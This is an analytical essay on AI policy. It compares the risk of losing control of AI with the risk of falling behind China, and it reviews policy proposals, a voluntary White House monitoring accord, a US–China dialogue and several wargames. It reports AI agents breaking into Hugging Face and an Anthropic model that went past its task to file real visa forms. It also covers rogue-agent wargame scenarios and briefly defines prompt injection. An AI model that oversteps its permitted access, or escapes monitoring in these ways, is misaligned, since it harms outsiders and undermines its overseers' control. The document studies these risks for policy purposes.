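Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, and the August pauses covered only some kinds of training, so they probably used up even less. The lead also probably didn't make the pauses possible. The companies stopped after their own agents had attacked outsiders, and they might have done so even if China had been level with them, if only to avoid lawsuits and new laws. Still, the pauses are evidence against the claim that companies in a close race never stop. OpenAI's September pause is a harder test because it had no fixed end date, and the longer such a pause lasts, the more it depends on having a lead.

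There is no clear sign that China gained. ChinaTalk's later estimate of 6 to 7 months is close to earlier ones, but these estimates are too imprecise to show a loss of two weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that many users have moved to cheaper models, including Chinese ones, but attributes the shift to price.

American competitors were better placed to benefit from OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week, though it must have done most of the training earlier. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and thezvi agrees that it sometimes does. If a company loses customers each time it pauses, it has a reason to keep the next pause short even when China is far behind.

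## How the ranking changes the policies recommended

A company that paused would lose fewer customers if a government made its competitors pause too. Authors who want more than voluntary restraint therefore address governments, as do those who want to hold China back. People who disagree about which threat is greater sometimes ask for the same policy, but some policies reduce one threat by increasing the other.

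### What each author asks for

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. Scott Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what they were doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

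If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing. It could do this with a kill switch, or the two sides could build their new data centers in third countries near their rivals, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying them there would kill nobody and be less likely to start a war. According to the plan, verification is feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. It estimates that the necessary hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

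MIRI goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposing to postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. The proposal is based on the view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, but MIRI thinks governments would need a response even if the chance were only 10 percent. MIRI also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

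Anthropic made three requests in May, all meant to preserve the American lead:

- Close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, sales of chipmaking equipment and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers.
- Stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, for example by making it clearly illegal and helping American developers share information about it.
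- Promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

CNAS makes nine recommendations in *Superpowers and AGI*. Four would help the United States compete: keeping American resources and technology out of Chinese AI, limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, offering other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A fifth is to run an exercise testing when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other four would have the government balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, open diplomatic channels with allies and China, and cushion AGI's effects on society. None of the nine is mainly about alignment, although loss of control is one of the paper's five mechanisms.

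RAND's report on its eight scenarios makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help policymakers understand possible futures and prepare for them. Other RAND work is more prescriptive. Frelinger and Mueller argue for making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

Some authors combine policies that others treat as alternatives. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarizes IFP's report, adds a longer lead over China, diplomacy, and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin supports stronger export controls even though his main worry is AI itself. He also thinks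 Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they protect their weights from Chinese theft.

### Seven policies and their side effects

The last column describes what a policy might do to the threat it is not mainly meant to counter.

| Policy | Threat it mainly counters | Who recommends it | Effect on the other threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Rival-state advantage | Anthropic, CNAS, Wiblin | Could buy time for safety, or make a joint slowdown harder |
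| Security of model weights | Both | Wiblin, Amodei | Little harm, unless secrecy keeps outside testers away |
| Testing by outsiders | Loss of control | Federation of American Scientists, Amodei | May use up a few weeks of the lead |
| A halt or treaty | Loss of control | MIRI, AI Futures Project | Large if China cheats or does not join |
| Talks with China | Both | CNAS, Anthropic, Noahpinion | Little, unless talks replace other measures |
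| Sabotage or theft of a rival's AI | Rival-state advantage | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (sabotage), CNAS (preparing for theft) | Sabotage could stop a dangerous project; theft could spread a misaligned system |
| Resilient infrastructure | Both | Frelinger and Mueller, Noahpinion | Limits some of the damage, but does not slow development |

The table includes sabotage because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that the threat of it will deter a bid for dominance. Sabotage is the hardest policy to classify because it can counter loss of control as well as rival states, but if China retaliates, both governments may rush to put their remaining systems into military use.

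### Denying China chips while asking for an agreement

The United States might want China to accept limits on its AI while denying China the chips it needs to compete. Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would improve the American negotiating position if the United States wants a treaty. Anthropic similarly expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

But controls are useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something. In Anthropic's good future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so Beijing would be negotiating with a country that intended to stay ahead whatever China signed. Wiblin's version leaves more room for a trade. For example, Washington could allow chip sales to China only for data centers that American inspectors could visit and, if the deal failed, disable. That would fit Plan A but give up some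 of the advantage Anthropic wants to keep.

Stopping chip smuggling is easier to reconcile with a treaty than broader controls are, because inspectors cannot count chips that China obtained secretly. *Plan A* argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects. China would be harder to monitor if it made its own advanced chips, since American sales records would cover less of its computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, there is still time to agree on how to count Chinese chips before China makes enough of them to matter.

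### Stealing an AGI

CNAS's advice to prepare to steal a Chinese AGI makes sense if the AGI will obey whoever runs it, because a successful theft would cancel much of China's advantage. If the AGI is misaligned, the theft would put a system with the same flawed goals in American data centers. The thieves might get the weights without a full record of the training, which would make it harder to tell what goals the system had learned.

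The danger the theft adds depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese system is misaligned, and that each country running a misaligned system has an independent 50 percent chance of losing control of it. The risk that at least one country loses control is 15 percent if only China runs the system and 22.5 percent if both do. The more likely an official thinks China is to lose control of a misaligned AGI anyway, the less risk they should see the theft as adding.

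CNAS's recommendation covers both stealing a Chinese model and working out the method behind it, which carry different risks. A stolen model would come with whatever goals it already has. If Americans instead used the method to train their own model, they could choose the training and test the result, though this would take longer. Researchers could use a stolen model more safely by studying it in a sealed data center for hidden goals, and they could warn Beijing if they found any.

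Washington would steal the system because China was ahead, and would then be under great pressure to use it at once. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable pointed out that the government would not deploy a weapon it considered unreliable or poorly understood, and they wanted similar standards for AI in national security. Meeting those standards with a stolen AGI might take up the months in which it was most valuable.

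American preparations to steal China's AGI could be useful even if the theft never happened. If Beijing expected the Americans to copy its AGI within months, it would gain less from being first and have less reason to hurry. It would also have more reason to guard its systems, which might keep them away from terrorists as well as American spies.

### Measures that suit either ranking

About 80 people attended the federation's roundtable at the US Capitol in September 2025. They looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful without a confident prediction about when AGI will arrive. The January 2026 report presents six policy options:

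- Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and choose signs that would warn of its approach.
- Give the government the staff and tools to test advanced AI systems itself.
- Plan and rehearse for misuse, loss of control and escalation between states.
- Set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents.
- Create a coordination hub for AI risks, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
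- Work more closely with allies, especially those in the chip supply chain.

An official worried about China could use the warning signs to judge how close the country is to AGI, while a colleague worried about loss of control could use them to decide when an American model needs stricter tests. The roundtable's participants also distinguished escalation over AI, such as a government attacking to stop a rival from getting ahead, from escalation through AI, such as a military system giving bad advice in a crisis. Contingency plans could cover both kinds of escalation.

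These six options mostly help governments notice and respond to danger. None would stop a company from training a more capable model or China from buying chips, which is probably why people who rank the two threats in opposite order can support them. The options also don't settle whether to switch off a suspect American system while China keeps its own running.

People also disagree about which measures are safe to take under uncertainty. IFP lists a longer lead over China among its "low-regret" measures, but someone who believes the race is the main danger might regret it a great deal. Someone who thinks superintelligence is two years away might also regret spending those years on definitions.

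### Whether the ranking explains the differences

The ranking explains who asks for a halt. MIRI asks for one, and the AI Futures Project wants a slowdown lasting years. Anthropic did not ask for a halt in May, and CNAS does not ask for one either. The ranking explains support for export controls much less well, since both Anthropic and Wiblin support them. Wiblin expects the controls to help with an eventual treaty, while Anthropic mainly wants democracies to stay ahead.

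Beliefs about when AGI will arrive explain some of the remaining differences in policy recommendations. A new government testing body might take several years to hire good staff, which is reasonable if AGI is ten years away but too slow if it is two. CNAS makes no judgment about when AGI will arrive and recommends balancing short-term and long-term investments. In one set of RAND exercises, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had.

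Trust in government matters at least as much. Plan A and MIRI's agreement both depend on the US government restraining American companies and the Chinese government keeping its promises. Someone who fears loss of control but expects China to cheat will probably prefer something like Amodei's plan, which slows American companies only as far as their lead allows. Participants in the federation's roundtable doubted that a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AGI would work, partly because private companies do most of the research.

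Self-interest explains some of the differences, but less than critics suggest. Anthropic would profit from all three of the requests it made in May. A slower pace is less obviously in its commercial interest, but Amodei called for one in September, about a month before the company filed for a public share offering. Rules could still help a company that already leads the market. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

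Donors' interests don't predict policies very well either. Kreps and colleagues disclose that funders of AI-safety work support RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, but RAND's Rideout strategy is not a plan for slowing AI. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety group, paid for the federation's work, but the six options don't include a halt.

Anthropic offers the best comparison, because its leadership and business stayed much the same while Amodei's emphasis changed between May and September. He added outside evaluators and a slower pace to his recommendations but kept the chip controls. This suggests that people can change their ranking and add policies without dropping old ones. The evidence is limited, though, because his view of the timing had also changed, and he now feared a dangerous swarm within a year.

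### The White House accord

The US government's main response to the danger of uncontrolled AI in 2026 was voluntary. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

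1. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors check the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

The accord covers the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. However, the auditors assess the company's controls, which is less demanding than testing the model for hidden aims. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

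A new case soon tested the government's approach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself in October.

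The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the task force is considering mandatory reporting.

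This is close to one of the federation's no-regrets options, but the roundtable's participants wanted companies to be able to report problems without fear of punishment. Clayton is promising to hold companies responsible, and the FTC is already investigating several of them. A company that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit has a reason to define "incident" narrowly. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies had often disclosed earlier breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

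At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed progress on national reporting standards but did not announce a binding rule. Its report to the president is due within 120 days of the task force's creation in October, so it should arrive in early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government about breaches.

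Congress could act first, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and by Wiblin's count Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. He expects measures with support in both parties, such as protecting model weights and tightening export controls, to be the easiest to pass. He is less sure about mandatory incident reporting. The bills in his plan with the best chance of passing are therefore mostly about China, even though his main concern is AI.

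### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious incidents, with another exchange due by November. On November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

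VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on November 16 that the alert system was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. In an incident as fast as the one at Hugging Face, officials might lose hours finding the right person to call.

Meanwhile, Washington was increasing pressure on China. On November 15, the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. The next day, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. This is part of what Anthropic had asked for in May. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened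 countermeasures.

The leaders still met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. Chip controls did not end the talks, which is some evidence that denial and diplomacy are compatible. But the two leaders announced no major breakthrough, and a general agreement to cooperate commits China to far less than accepting limits on its AI would.

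The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. The understanding might reduce the risk of an automated war, but it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since no army was using them.

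Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but also that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The administration's actions suggest that it ranks the threat from China above loss of control, since its chip restrictions on China are legally binding while the accord meant to keep American AI under control is voluntary. That could change if the task force recommends mandatory reporting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce is due to expire in January, and the dispute over chips is unresolved.

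## What officials chose when exercises changed the threat

Outsiders usually have to infer how a government ranks the two threats from its actions, many of which have other motives. In a tabletop exercise, the designers can change the threat and see whether the players' advice changes. RAND has run a series of these exercises on AGI. Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND mainly wants to know which plans and tools officials would need in a crisis, so the evidence about how they rank the threats is a by-product.

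In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" sessions, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, then recommend what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they make a new recommendation. According to Smith and colleagues, players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

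### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups tried to identify the most likely culprit, because their advice depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. They judged these responses mutually exclusive, since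 the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation.

In the second turn, a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in all four sessions now said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for discussing rogue AI.

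These results suggest that players can reverse their policy toward China depending on who or what is behind an attack. But no group played a version in which China turned out to be responsible, so the only evidence about that case is what players said they would do. In the second turn, the attack had also become global and much harder to stop, which might have led some players to call Beijing even if a Chinese operation had started it.

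The reversal was also incomplete, because players worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter it while the United States dealt with the attack. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players wanted, and none of them is a halt to AI development. One of the plans would keep AI research going during a cyberattack, because at least some players in every session thought that only AI-enabled defenses could cope with AI-enabled attacks. Evidence that an AI is out of control is the best reason to slow down in *AI 2027*, but it can be a reason for people already under attack to build more AI.

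Many players doubted that anything would work once the agents had spread so far. They considered measures ranging from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and concluded that the most useful preparations would have to come before the crisis.

### When nobody knows who did it

Some responses to an attack make sense whoever carried it out. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For everything else they needed attribution, a judgment about who was responsible, and many wanted the government to get faster at it.

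When officials are unsure who is behind an attack, their ranking of the threats can affect how they respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating China as a partner when it was really the attacker would do 10 units of harm. Mobilizing against China when a rogue AI was really responsible would do 30, because the AI agents would keep spreading and a war might start. An official who accepts these estimates should mobilize only if she is more than 75 percent sure that China did it. Her colleague thinks a rogue AI would be easier to contain and puts the second harm at 10, so he should mobilize if he is more than 50 percent sure. If intelligence agencies put the probability that China did it at 70 percent, she would treat China as a partner and he would mobilize. They disagree only when the probability is between 50 and 75 percent, and better attribution would make that less likely.

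Officials who rank the threats by likelihood may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose investigators find a clue that is four times as likely to appear if a rogue AI was responsible as if China was. Someone who began 80 percent sure that China did it should now be 50 percent sure, while someone who began at 50 percent should now be at 20 percent.

Players wanted to know who owned the AI agents and whether the attack was deliberate. Correctly tracing the attack might answer only the first question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, but OpenAI had not ordered the attack. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to an American power network, investigators could correctly trace the attack to China, and the president could go to war over an accident.

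### Cyber Surprise

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's summary of RAND's report on six wargame sessions in 2025, describes a RAND scenario called Cyber Surprise. American intelligence learns that China has a new AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair flaws in software. As it comes into use, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and disruptions cripple Taiwan's networks just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state could be responsible, LING MAO could have escaped its operators' control, or a third party could be exploiting the confusion.

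Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures anyway because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks, which several thought the United States would lose if it waited. Some also raised the idea of stealing the model.

In Robot Insurgency, players based their response on who was responsible, while many in Cyber Surprise were ready to act without knowing. This may be because players in Cyber Surprise hear about a Chinese breakthrough first, so when the attacks come they already suspect China and are losing more access to its networks each day. However, different people played the two scenarios, and some groups may simply have been more hawkish.

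If LING MAO was out of control, sabotage might have stopped it, or might have disabled the networks that Chinese engineers needed to contain it. A player who considered only the Chinese state would have had no reason to worry about that risk.

The newsletter presents Cyber Surprise as a cyber confrontation between America and China. RAND also includes it in a study of loss of control, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Both descriptions are fair, and whichever players settle on early in a session could well determine what they recommend at the end.

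### Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the players ranked the threats themselves. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. RAND's plot summary doesn't mention an AI system disobeying anyone.

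Predd and colleagues found that players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Players who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage over China to reach a mutual understanding with Beijing for long-term human security.

This is the most direct evidence from RAND's exercises that how players rank the threats affects the policies they recommend, since people who had heard the same briefing gave different advice. But it is only a correlation. A player who had distrusted Beijing for years might fear falling behind and also reject an entente, whatever he thought about misalignment. Players might also choose a policy first and justify it afterward. For example, someone who wants to fund an American AGI project has a reason to describe the safety risks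 as small.

Players' choices also depended on whether they thought China could meet its 12-month deadline and whether they believed the American company's claim. Someone who considered loss of control the main threat but thought the company had only built a better chatbot might see no need to make concessions to Beijing yet. The players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended more capital and looser energy regulations, and identified government data, some of it classified, that could help the companies.

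### Exercises that fix the threat in advance

In many exercises, the designers have already chosen the threat. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one such exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the legislators played the US government while an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

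The war game's crisis begins in the summer of 2027, when a huge Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan and hackers prepare to attack the transport networks that American forces would need. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that US spy agencies had assessed earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. It also quotes Representative Michael McCaul, one of the players, as saying that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI.

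Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI, such as shipment-planning software and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later corrupted cargo-scheduling data by attacking logistics software that the legislators had left undefended.

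Under these rules, an attacker does better by concentrating its tokens on a few targets. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who knows this can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all four. The legislators spread their defenses widely and would probably have lost something to any competent attacker. The game shows only that the agent could find gaps. CSIS says it demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but nobody could compare the agent's moves with what Chinese commanders would have done.

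CSIS recommends renewing the law on sharing information about cyber threats, funding state and local cyberdefenses, watching how adversaries use AI, and protecting the commercial software that the military depends on. It also recommends manual backup procedures and limits on what AI agents may do, both of which would also help against a rogue AI. But the legislators faced only an attack by the Chinese state, so the game can't show whether they would have advised something else against a different threat. CSIS opens its account with the attack on Hugging Face, which no government ordered, and then discusses Beijing's ambitions in AI.

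RAND has also run exercises in which China is the adversary throughout. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI, including over job losses and safety, and later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Even so, players struggled to identify who was behind the campaign in time to respond. The recommendations include credible safety commitments from AI companies to strengthen public trust against foreign influence. A group worried about loss of control might also have asked for safety commitments, but it would probably have cared more about whether they made the AI safer than whether the public believed them.

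Officials face different problems when the adversaries are criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals carry out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate AI, because they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They found it politically damaging to act against a company that their own government had promoted.

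### Intelligence Rising

AI-safety researchers have their own exercise, Intelligence Rising, which grew out of work at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policies and decides where to put its AI research. Each team has its own victory conditions, but everyone can also lose.

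When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. The facilitator typically rolls even if the players agree to develop AI slowly and nobody cheats, so the game can still end in loss of control.

No team in these games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players worked on AI risk or were training to, so they presumably took loss of control seriously. They still accepted the risk, often when another team was about to deploy its own system. This is evidence that people's ranking of the threats does not determine what they do.

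In Two Moonshots, by contrast, players who emphasized safety were willing to give up an advantage. They were advising an imaginary president and had nothing to win themselves. Teams in Intelligence Rising had victory conditions to meet in a game that was nearly over, and some players may have just wanted to see the result of the dice roll. Real officials and executives have more to lose than either group, but they also have much stronger incentives to win.

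Although the designers built the game around the risks of advanced AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war as they ran it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one of them broke the agreement. The facilitators now think a good outcome often requires an agreement protecting each country's independence, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. They have also become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement is in place.

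That conclusion partly reflects how players portrayed China's government, which they usually made at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. Of the games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China. An AI trained on Chinese hacking played Beijing in Red Kraken, so the hacking it carried out is not good evidence about the real Chinese government. The same is true of Beijing's caution in Intelligence Rising, where people interested in AI risk often played the role.

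### Why the evidence is weak

Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues mostly combine the sessions, so readers can't tell whether officials and analysts wanted different things. RAND also favored inviting people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and a real cabinet might not include anyone like that.

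Players in RAND's sessions also discussed courses of action that the designers supplied, which they could criticize or add to. A group that never proposes a joint halt may have considered and rejected the idea, or may have spent its two hours on the supplied options. The designers made small changes to the scenario and options between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when developing an exercise, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

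The findings come from notetakers, who listened for key issues and for the capabilities and plans that players wanted, and from RAND analysts, who then used the notes to identify the issues on which decisions had depended. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, which covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 participants. They also found that recommendations consistently depended on players' judgments about key issues. The method almost guarantees this general finding, because the analysts were looking for such issues. The more informative finding is that players of Robot Insurgency chose attribution as one of them.

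The 50 players don't amount to 50 independent opinions. A former deputy secretary who speaks first and confidently can sway a whole table, so the four sessions are closer to four observations. Players also represented an office, so someone who played the secretary of defense and put China first may have been expressing the department's priorities instead of their own.

The exercises are still good at revealing missing plans, such as a back channel to Beijing, because only one player needs to notice a gap. They are much less suited to estimating how strongly officials' ranking of the threats affects policy, which requires comparing people who differ only in that ranking.

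### An experiment that would isolate the ranking

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe alternative conditions games, in which researchers vary the circumstances and compare the decisions. RAND may do something like this with Robot Insurgency by letting future players attribute the attack quickly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says another RAND game, Breakwater, should help show how beliefs about AI progress affect a country's willingness to attack its rival's AI program. Breakwater assumes a race between the United States and China, so comparing the two threats would require a different experiment.

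Researchers could run one as follows:

1. Before the session, each official privately estimates the probability and harm of both threats, and says when they expect AGI.
2. The researchers randomly assign each group of officials one of two accurate briefings. One sets out the best evidence that China is the greater danger, and the other does the same for loss of control. They then check whether the briefings changed anyone's ranking.
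3. Every group faces the same attack, with the same deaths and the same damage. At random, some learn that China ordered it, some that a rogue AI did it, and some that nobody knows.
4. Before any discussion, each official divides 100 points among the same policies. The list includes options from both AI-safety researchers and defense planners, with space for the official's own ideas. They divide the points again at the end.
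5. Researchers who don't know which briefing a group received analyze the answers.

The exercise has six versions, one for each combination of two briefings and three findings about the attack. The table gives invented pre-discussion results for one policy, cooperation with China.

| What players learn about the attack | Points after the briefing on China | Points after the briefing on loss of control |
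|---|---|---|
| China ordered it | 10 | 15 |
| Nobody knows who did it | 30 | 55 |
| A rogue AI did it | 70 | 75 |

Results like these would mean that officials' ranking of the two threats matters mainly when they don't know who is responsible. The briefings make a difference of 25 points in that case and only 5 in the others, while changing the culprit from China to a rogue AI makes a difference of 60. If the briefings made a difference of 25 points in every row, officials' rankings would affect their advice even when they knew the culprit. If the briefings changed the rankings but not the advice, people who want different policies probably disagree about something else, such as whether China would keep an agreement.

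With 240 officials, each version would have 40. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 points, chance alone would often produce gaps of 5 or 6 points between versions. Researchers could be fairly confident that a gap of 25 points wasn't due to chance, but not a gap of 5. Studying the advice officials gave after talking to each other would require more sessions, because 20 groups of 12 would provide only three or four groups for each version. RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, so the number of sessions is manageable, but finding 240 willing officials would be harder.
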